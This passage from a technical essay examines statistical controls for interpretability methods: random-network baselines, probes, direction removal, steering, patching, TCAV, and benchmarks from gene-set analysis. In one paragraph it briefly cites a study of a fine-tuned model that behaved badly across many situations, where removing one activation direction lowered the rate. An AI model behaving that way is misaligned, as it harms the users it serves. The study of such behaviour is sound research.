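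For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had a language model describe what activated each one. The language model used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

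A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe accurately, and a random network has many such features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, but in random networks it stayed low. They allow that autoencoders may find more in trained networks, but argue that the usual scores don't reveal it.

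Later studies found measures that do separate trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 also got high description scores, but they didn't reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. Of 175 candidate features, none met its threshold in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in a random Mistral. This result is encouraging, but the study used one random copy of each model, and ranking a trained network against a single random one can't give a p-value below 0.5.

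*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had random rules for when each feature activates. A third could adjust its directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through its features, the baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

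The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training moves it towards. That is far higher than the similarity between two unrelated directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02. The autoencoder could learn a lot within the limit, so its good scores don't prove that learning is unnecessary.

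### Readable but not used

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the concept. In the extreme case of the random BERT, a probe can read sentiment from a network whose output is meaningless. Trained networks can also represent a concept that their task doesn't require, as Ravichander and colleagues found with verb tense.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) shows that a highly readable direction can have a fairly weak effect on behaviour, even in a model as large as Llama-3.1-70B. The paper looks for directions that distinguish headings for code from headings for reasoning, then pushes the model's activations along them to discourage it from using tools. All the directions have the same length.

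| Direction | How well it separates headings (0.5 is chance) | Average tool use after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Difference of averages | Not as well as the probe | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly but was far worse at changing the behaviour than the difference of averages. One possible reason is that the probe's direction partly serves to cancel distractors, as in the example with stripes and brightness. To find out whether the network uses a concept, the analyst has to change something and see how the output responds.

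### Removing a direction

To remove a concept, the analyst subtracts the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along the concept's direction $v$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Researchers measure the resulting change in behaviour, such as a fall in accuracy or in how often the model gives a certain kind of answer.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this with Llama-3.3-70B, which responded to 42 of 100 prompts about conflicting values by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The paper computed the direction from half the prompts, as a difference of averages just before the response began, and removed it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. It then repeated this with the halves swapped.

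| Clarifying questions | No removal | Concept direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second test half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random removal changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each half, but it didn't change how often the model asked a question.

This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the control could be stricter. The paper describes the random direction as having equal norm, but this makes no difference because the formula removes the same component whatever the vector's length. The random direction should instead match the concept direction's energy, meaning the average squared size of the activations' component along it. In a layer with 8,192 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/8,192 of the total energy, and a concept direction may have many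 times more. Removing the concept direction could then do more damage simply because it removes more energy.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether removing a probe direction from smaller networks lowers accuracy because of the direction's high energy. Most probe directions had tens of times the energy of a random direction, so Jiang also removed random directions with energy within 20% of the probe direction's. The networks lost at most 0.4% of their accuracy above chance, so energy didn't explain the damage from removing probe directions, at least in these networks.

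Comparing a fitted direction with a random one can also be unfair, because the random direction isn't fitted to anything. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three fitted directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random ones had no effect. When the paper fitted the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The Llama study avoided this problem by fitting on each half of its data and testing on the other.

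### Removing the whole concept

Removing one direction often leaves the concept in place. Suppose a network records stripes in two units, so that a striped photo gives (1, 1) and any other photo gives (0, 0). If a probe reads only the first unit, removing its direction changes these to (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a new probe can read stripes from the second unit.

Jiang found that a concept can still be read from a network after a direction encoding it is removed. The networks tracked either the depth of nested brackets or parity, which is whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. In one network, a probe read parity with 98.7% accuracy before the removal, and a new probe read it with 98.8% accuracy afterwards. A small fall in performance therefore doesn't show that the network can work without the concept. A large fall shows that the network depends on that direction, but not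 necessarily on the concept.

Jiang instead removes the probe's direction, then repeats this with new probes until none beats guessing or the process reaches a set limit. The control removes an equal number of random directions. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on parity, removing 256 of 768 dimensions this way reduced accuracy above chance by 71%, compared with 2.4% for random directions. For Mamba-130M, the reductions were 89% and 1.3%.

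Removing random directions is an essential control when the number of directions is large. Small networks with 128 dimensions per layer lost between 31% and 64% of their accuracy on brackets when 100 random directions were removed. With 32 directions removed, the small transformer lost 83% of its accuracy when they were the probes' directions and only 4% when they were random.

Parity is also an easy case because it is the answer the network has to give, so it would be surprising if removing it did no harm. Tense in a model that answers questions, or stripes in a zebra classifier, would be a harder test of whether the method distinguishes used concepts from unused ones.

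The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. In Mamba-130M, bracket depth was most readable at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of removal four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points. The random-direction control must therefore use the same layer as the concept direction. If the analyst tried 24 layers and kept the most sensitive one, each random direction should also be tried at all 24 layers and judged at its most sensitive one.

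A control intervention can also be chosen to do about as much general damage to the model as the intervention being tested. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies a model that behaved badly in a wide range of situations after fine-tuning. Removing one direction reduced the bad behaviour from about 21% of responses to about 10%. A random removal that reduced the text's coherence by a similar amount left the rate at about 22%, so general damage does not explain the improvement.

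### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction instead of removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The analyst measures how the behaviour changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies. In the Llama study, strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 produced clarifying questions in 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86% of responses. The steady rise is persuasive, but the typical activation vector at that layer had a length of 12.1, so at strengths of −12 and 12 the added vector was about as long as the activation. The study compared steered responses only with unsteered ones, and used random directions as controls for removal but not for steering.

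A random push can change behaviour as well. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had the model OLMo-3.1-32B write stories while they steered it towards or away from "social" events, which change the relationships between characters. The direction came from a probe that predicted whether the next event would be social. They generated 100 stories per condition and compared the share of social events with that in unsteered stories:

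| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| 32 | +26.1 points | −32.7 points |

A random direction of the same length also reduced the share of social events at both strengths. Damage alone can therefore lower the share, so the rises are better evidence than the falls. A story with no recognisable events counted as zero, and at the higher strength, 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events had none. In Gemma-4-31B, where the next event was about as readable, steering in either direction reduced the share at high strengths and often ruined the text.

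*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that pushing models along a language direction switched them between Chinese and English much more reliably than pushing them equally far in random directions. However, random pushes also made some larger Qwen models drift towards English, so the relevant baseline is the effect of random pushes on the same model, which may not be zero.

Matching controls by length is right for steering, though not for removal, but the length also has to suit the model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that unscaled concept vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations across different sizes of Qwen3, so the same nominal strength was a different intervention in each. They set the strength as a fixed share of the activations' length, and used some concepts to choose the layer and strength before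 testing on others.

For a concept such as Paris to pass, its direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to fail. In five Qwen3 models, 71% to 100% of concepts passed, compared with 25% to 88% at a layer and strength picked by hand. The effect rose and then fell as the strength increased, so testing only one strength can give a misleading result.

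The comparison with Tokyo is the harder part of this test to pass, because random directions are a very weak control in a large layer. Suppose the output responds to small steps according to its gradient, and the layer has 8,192 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$. A concept direction with a similarity of 0.05 would be 4.5 standard deviations from the mean for random directions, although it accounts for only 0.25% of the gradient's squared length. Many directions with some link to the output could therefore pass the comparison with random directions.

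A random direction is also not a valid control if the intervention can get information about the concept from another source. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns a different steering strength for each context. With this method, even random directions could steer models successfully, which they rarely could with one fixed strength. The learned strengths evidently supplied much of the information about the concept that the random directions lacked.

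### Editing the input

An analyst can also change the concept in the photo or text and leave the network alone. For $n$ pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, the quantity is the average difference in the output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i^{\text{with}}) - f(x_i^{\text{without}})\bigr]$$

Pahde and colleagues checked their CAVs with pairs of this kind, using photos of skin lesions with and without a timestamp. The method doesn't require a direction, so it doesn't depend on whether a CAV represents stripes.

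A neutral edit serves as a control for an intervention, much as a random direction does for a concept direction. Suppose painting out the stripes on 100 zebras lowers the average zebra score by 3.0, while editing the same area but keeping the stripes, perhaps by changing the fur texture, lowers it by 2.2. Then only 0.8 of the drop is specific to stripes, and the rest comes from disturbing the picture.

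For a photo, the neutral edit should change as many pixels as the concept edit, and by about as much, instead of being matched on length. It should also shift the activations at the layer of interest by a similar distance and leave the animal equally easy to recognise as an animal. For an edit that changes a sentence's tense by replacing "was" with "is", the controls could be other one-word changes that keep the sentence grammatical. A perfect edit may be impossible, since a zebra without stripes is close to being a horse.

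### The null hypothesis behind each control

| Control | Null hypothesis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The concept isn't readable at all | Self-contained |
| Untrained networks | Training made the concept no more readable | Self-contained |
| Random labels for words | The concept is no more readable than an arbitrary one | Competitive |
| No intervention | The intervention changes nothing | Self-contained |
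| Random directions | The concept direction has no more effect than arbitrary ones | Competitive, but weak |
| Matched directions for other concepts, or matched edits | The concept has no more effect than comparable changes | Competitive |

A single random direction can't properly test a competitive null, for the same reason that a single random network can't. The Llama study's p-values for removal, 0.004 and 0.000008, come from a test that counts the prompts whose responses changed. They are evidence that removing this direction would also reduce clarifying questions on similar prompts, but they don't measure how rare it is for a direction to have this effect. Testing that with a p-value as low as 0.05 would take at least 19 random directions, and preferably some directions for other concepts as well.

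### Backup routes

Removing a concept can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, so an analyst who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters.

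The network could work through $A$, through $B$, or through both, and all three explanations fit equally well here. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. If the input is 0, however, setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanations that rely on only one of them. Steering can thus reveal a dependence that removal misses. In a large network, though, the analyst rarely knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

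*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behavior in language models. When one attention layer was knocked out, another had a larger effect and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the correct word's score with the drop in that score when the component is removed. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

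*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that the network repairs itself. It reports that some components already counteract others in the intact model. If weakening a component also weakens those that counteract it, the output falls less than expected, without any backup switching on. Under either explanation, a small fall in the output after a removal is weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter. Removing several routes through which the concept may affect the output together is a better test, provided the control removes as much.

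### Activations the network never produces

Steering can create an effect that plays no part in the network's normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output when an intervention pushes the activations outside their usual range.

Even a moderate intervention can move activations outside that range if the natural activations lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicts numbers from a normal distribution. Steering it in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 should pass through a distribution around 500. The predictions reached 500, but their spread was far too wide.

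Adding a random direction of equal length is only a partial control, since it may push activations outside their natural range in a different place and activate different pathways than the concept direction does. The analyst can also check how far the steered activations lie from natural ones, or use patching, which replaces the concept's component with its value from a real input instead of adding an arbitrary amount.

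Patching can also mislead. Jiang reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change the output as if the concept had changed, while actually working through a dormant parallel route. For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for striped photos and 0 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every photo, but later layers would add twice its value to the zebra score.

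An analyst tests the direction that weights both units equally, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, by copying its value from a striped photo with activations (1, 0) into a plain photo with activations (0, 0). The plain photo's activations become (0.5, 0.5), and its zebra score rises by 1. The rise comes entirely from the second unit, which never detects anything. The first unit detects stripes but has no effect on the score, so the test wrongly suggests that the network gets its information about stripes from this direction.

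Patching the two units separately would expose the problem. Later layers don't use the first unit, and the second is 0 in both photos, so neither patch would change the output. Comparison with random directions wouldn't expose it, because in a large layer most of them would contain very little of either unit. Researchers disagree about how often such cases arise, and some patches that look suspicious by this standard may belong to good explanations. But if an effect appears only when the patch combines a unit that has no effect on the output with one that is never active, the patch is not evidence that the network uses stripes.

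## Checking the tests where the right answer is known

A good test keeps its false-positive rate at the stated level and has high power to detect real effects. It needs both properties, because a test that always rejects has perfect power, and a test that rejects at random 5% of the time has the correct false-positive rate for a stated level of 5%. To check both, researchers need cases where they know which concepts matter, and they usually have to build them.

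### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues took photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on these photos, each with a different level of noise in the words. With 0% noise, the word always named the class, and with 30% noise, each photo had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. A network could learn to use the picture, the word or both.

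To find out whether each network used the picture or the caption, the researchers tested it on photos without captions. They expected accuracy to stay high if the network relied on the picture and fall if it relied on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, taken from photos of the class, and a caption concept, taken from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

The scores followed the accuracy closely. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the image concept. Kim and colleagues give no results for zebras. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, for two of the networks. People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time,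 compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy on photos without captions only approximates the ground truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It shows whether the network can classify a photo from the picture alone, but not whether the picture affects its decision more than the caption does. Suppose a network adds 2 to the cab score for a picture of a cab and 5 for the word "cab", and treats the other classes the same way. It will classify every photo without a caption correctly, but it will label a photo of a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber. Testing the networks on photos with wrong captions would have revealed this reliance on the caption.

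The experiment also has only two concepts per class, and neither was designed to be coherent but irrelevant to the class, like a logo stamped on random photos. The closest case is the caption in the network trained with 100% noise, where the word was unrelated to the class. Kim and colleagues don't report how often their significance test rejected the null hypothesis in that case, and one network wouldn't be enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

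### Textures and contrast

Pfau and colleagues get closer to the right answer by changing the concept in each image and recording how the network's output changes. In one benchmark, they added a spiral texture to pictures of T-shirts and a zigzag texture to pictures of other shirts, trained a network on them, and then blended a little of the zigzag texture into the test images. In the other, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in images of lymph nodes so that a network could use contrast as a clue, and then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%.

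The benchmarks measure how well a method ranks images by the network's response to the concept. Guessing would put 50% of pairs of images in the right order. On the textures, the fixed-size step that Pfau and colleagues propose got 64% of pairs right and TCAV's gradient measure got 53%. On contrast, the figures were 92% and 45%. The contrast comparison is harsh on TCAV, because it uses the layer where TCAV did worst out of four:

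| Layer, from early to late | Fixed-size step | TCAV's gradient measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

TCAV's result doesn't seem to come from the gradient treating the later layers as if they were linear, which is how Pfau and colleagues explain it. When they made the step 100 times smaller, its average effect also became 100 times smaller, as it would if the response were linear. The tiny step is almost the same thing as a gradient, yet it still got 81% of pairs right. The gap may instead come from how they measure the output. The fixed-size step uses changes in probability, as the true answer does, whereas they describe TCAV's measure in one comparison as a cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length.

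The textures were harder for both methods because they changed the activations in different directions for different garments, so no single CAV could represent them well.

Neither benchmark measures false positives. To check for those, Pfau and colleagues used the sharks and aprons described earlier, where they could only guess that the concepts were irrelevant. After a Bonferroni correction, their full method found none of these concepts significant, while TCAV still found all of them so. They point out that the right answer would be known in an untrained network, but CAVs are often less accurate there, so a low false-positive rate might not carry over to trained networks.

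### Shapes with known rules

Elements, an artificial dataset from Nicolson and colleagues, could be used to measure a false-positive rate. Its standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures, with a class for every combination of two or three of these, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". When a class specifies only two of the three properties, the third is irrelevant, as colour is to "striped squares" and texture is to "red squares". This gives 270 pairs of a class and an irrelevant concept to test in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues mainly use the dataset to show how scores can mislead, but an analyst could count how many of the 270 pairs are significant.

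However, as with the striped triangles, accurate labels don't prove that the network ignores an irrelevant colour. The analyst can check this by redrawing the same squares in another colour and comparing the scores, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast. Generating an image takes only 0.004 seconds. The CUTTIE simulation with planted DNA motifs avoided the problem by using a network written by hand, and did measure an error rate.

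### Shuffled patients and simulated genes

Genomics researchers have tested their methods on a much larger scale. In *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013) applied 16 methods to 42 datasets after shuffling the diagnoses, much as Gatti and colleagues did. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset. At a nominal level of 1%, 12 of the methods had false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2.5%. The other four, which all treat genes as the sampling unit, had rates from 4.9% to 37.9%. The overlap test also samples genes, but its rate was only 2.5%, perhaps because correlation affects counts less than averages.

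Shuffling covers only the case where no gene has changed. A method can pass this check and still give wrong results when many genes outside the set have changed, as GSEA did in the earlier example, where a set with no changed genes came out significant.

*Comparative evaluation of gene-set analysis methods* (Liu, Dinu and colleagues, 2007) compared three self-contained tests on sets of 100 simulated genes in two groups of ten people. When no gene differed between the groups and the p-values came from shuffling people between them, all three tests rejected the null hypothesis 4% to 5% of the time at a nominal 5%. When the p-values came from formulas, one of the tests, Global Test, rejected 7% to 11% of the time with one approximation and 3% or less with another. To judge whether a test's p-values are right, a reader therefore needs to know how they were computed as well as which test was used.

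Liu, Dinu and colleagues then planted a difference in 40 of the genes. Global Test had less power than one of its rivals until they rescaled every gene to the same variance. They also compared real cancer cells with and without mutations in the gene p53. For one set of genes in a p53 pathway, Global Test gave a p-value of 0.626 before rescaling and less than 0.001 afterwards. In the simulations, shuffling had kept the false-positive rate close to 5% with and without rescaling, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the loss of power.

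### Datasets with a known pathway

The 42 datasets, known as GEO2KEGG, also offer a check on real effects. Each one studies a disease that has its own gene set in a pathway database. If a dataset compares colorectal cancer with normal tissue, for example, a good method should give the "colorectal cancer" set a small p-value and rank it near the top. Here are six of the 16 methods:

| Method | False positives at a nominal 1% | Median p-value of the target set | Median rank of the target set |
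|---|---|---|---|
| GAGE | 37.9% | 0.002 | Top 36% |
| Global Test | 2.0% | 0.0001 | Top 28% |
| PADOG | 2.5% | 0.10 | Top 10% |
| Overlap test | 2.5% | 0.07 | Top 18% |
| GSEA | 2.3% | 0.18 | Top 33% |
| CAMERA | 0.5% | 0.31 | Top 43% |

GAGE often produces small p-values from shuffled data too, so its small p-values are not evidence of power. PADOG, which gives less weight to genes that belong to many sets, ranked the target best, but Tarca and colleagues had developed it themselves and had already tested it on 24 of the 42 datasets.

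*Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* (Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues, 2020) compared ten methods on these datasets and on 15 RNA sequencing datasets from cancer. Four of the methods, including GSEA and PADOG, often found no significant gene sets after correction for multiple testing, while Global Test and another self-contained method often found every set significant. Finding every set significant may well be correct for a self-contained test, since 34% to 79% of all genes had changed in the cancer datasets.

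*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* reviews 12 such comparisons and finds no method that did well in all of them. Results were inconsistent even for GSEA and the overlap test, the two most studied methods. Global Test found more significant sets than competitive methods in two comparisons and fewer in another.

Small differences between methods can also depend on how the benchmark is run. Yao reports that a new method based on gene embeddings beat GSEA on GEO2KEGG with a p-value of 0.041. When Yao calculated the enrichment p-values by shuffling diagnoses, which was feasible for only 21 of the datasets, the p-value for the comparison was 0.060. The second result used half the data, so it hardly contradicts the first, but neither is strong evidence.

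### Rewarding what is already known

The target pathways are ones people have already studied, so these benchmarks may give higher scores to methods that favour well-annotated sets. Suppose a database has 300 pathways, 15 of which are named after cancers, and every dataset in the benchmark compares a cancer with normal tissue. A method that ignores the data and always lists the 15 cancer pathways first would put the target in the top 5% every time, a better result than any method in the table achieves.

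The real benchmarks are slightly less lopsided than this, but 35 of the 42 diseases that Geistlinger and colleagues cover are cancers. They also replace the single target with a relevance score for every gene set, and the score depends partly on how often papers mention a gene and a disease together. By this measure, competitive methods ranked relevant sets higher than self-contained methods did. PADOG again came first, though not significantly ahead of the overlap test. Favouring genes with many annotations could help the overlap test, but it is unlikely to explain PADOG's success, because PADOG gives such genes less weight.

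Geistlinger and colleagues use a good control for this bias. They run the same method on data with shuffled diagnoses and calculate the relevance of that ranking too. A method that ranks cancer pathways highly regardless of the data will score just as well on the shuffled data, so only the improvement over shuffled data is evidence for the method.

Concept tests need a similar control. A list of words that often appear near "zebra" would put stripes near the top, yet when a test ranks stripes first for zebras, people tend to take this as evidence that the test works.

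### A calibration check with meaningless sets

Anyone who runs a concept test can check its false-positive rate without a special dataset. If a null hypothesis is true and the p-values are right, 1% of them will be at or below 0.01, 5% at or below 0.05 and 50% at or below 0.5. In other words, they will be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The check is to produce many p-values from concept sets that mean nothing:

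1. Draw 200 sets of random photos, each as large as the real concept set, and keep each set fixed.
2. Put each set through the whole analysis as if it were stripes, with the same layers, number of runs, test and corrections. If the analyst reports only the best of ten layers for stripes, each random set also gets its best of ten.
3. Sort the 200 p-values and plot the $k$-th smallest against $k/201$.

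The points should lie close to the diagonal. About 10 of the 200 p-values should be at or below 0.05, and anything from 4 to 16 is compatible with a correct test if the p-values are independent. This count will vary more if all the sets share the same random batches. Geistlinger and colleagues saw similar variation when they shuffled diagnoses 1,000 times. Error rates averaged about 5%, but were far higher in some shuffles for self-contained methods, presumably because correlated gene sets tend to pass or fail together.

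Points far below the diagonal mean the p-values are too small. In the last-layer example, 58% of the p-values from the t-test with 30 runs would be at or below 0.01, and 90% would be at or below 0.5. Even 20 random sets would reveal an error of this size, since about 13 would be significant at 0.05 instead of one. Points far above the diagonal mean the test is too cautious and probably lacks power. The permutation test in a linear last layer is the extreme case, because all its p-values are 1.

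Random photos have no theme, so this check can't show how the test performs on a coherent concept that the network doesn't use. To check that, the analyst has to plant a concept, for example by stamping a small blue star on a random half of the training photos, regardless of class. The analyst should then train several networks on these photos and test each one for the concept "star". A network may still learn a chance link between stars and a class, so the analyst should also add and remove the star on new photos to see whether the class score changes.

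The same set-up can measure the test's power. The analyst puts the star on 60% of zebra photos and 40% of the others, then on 80% and 20%, and so on. At each level, the analyst trains several networks and records how often the test detects the star. As before, adding and removing the star shows how much each network uses it.
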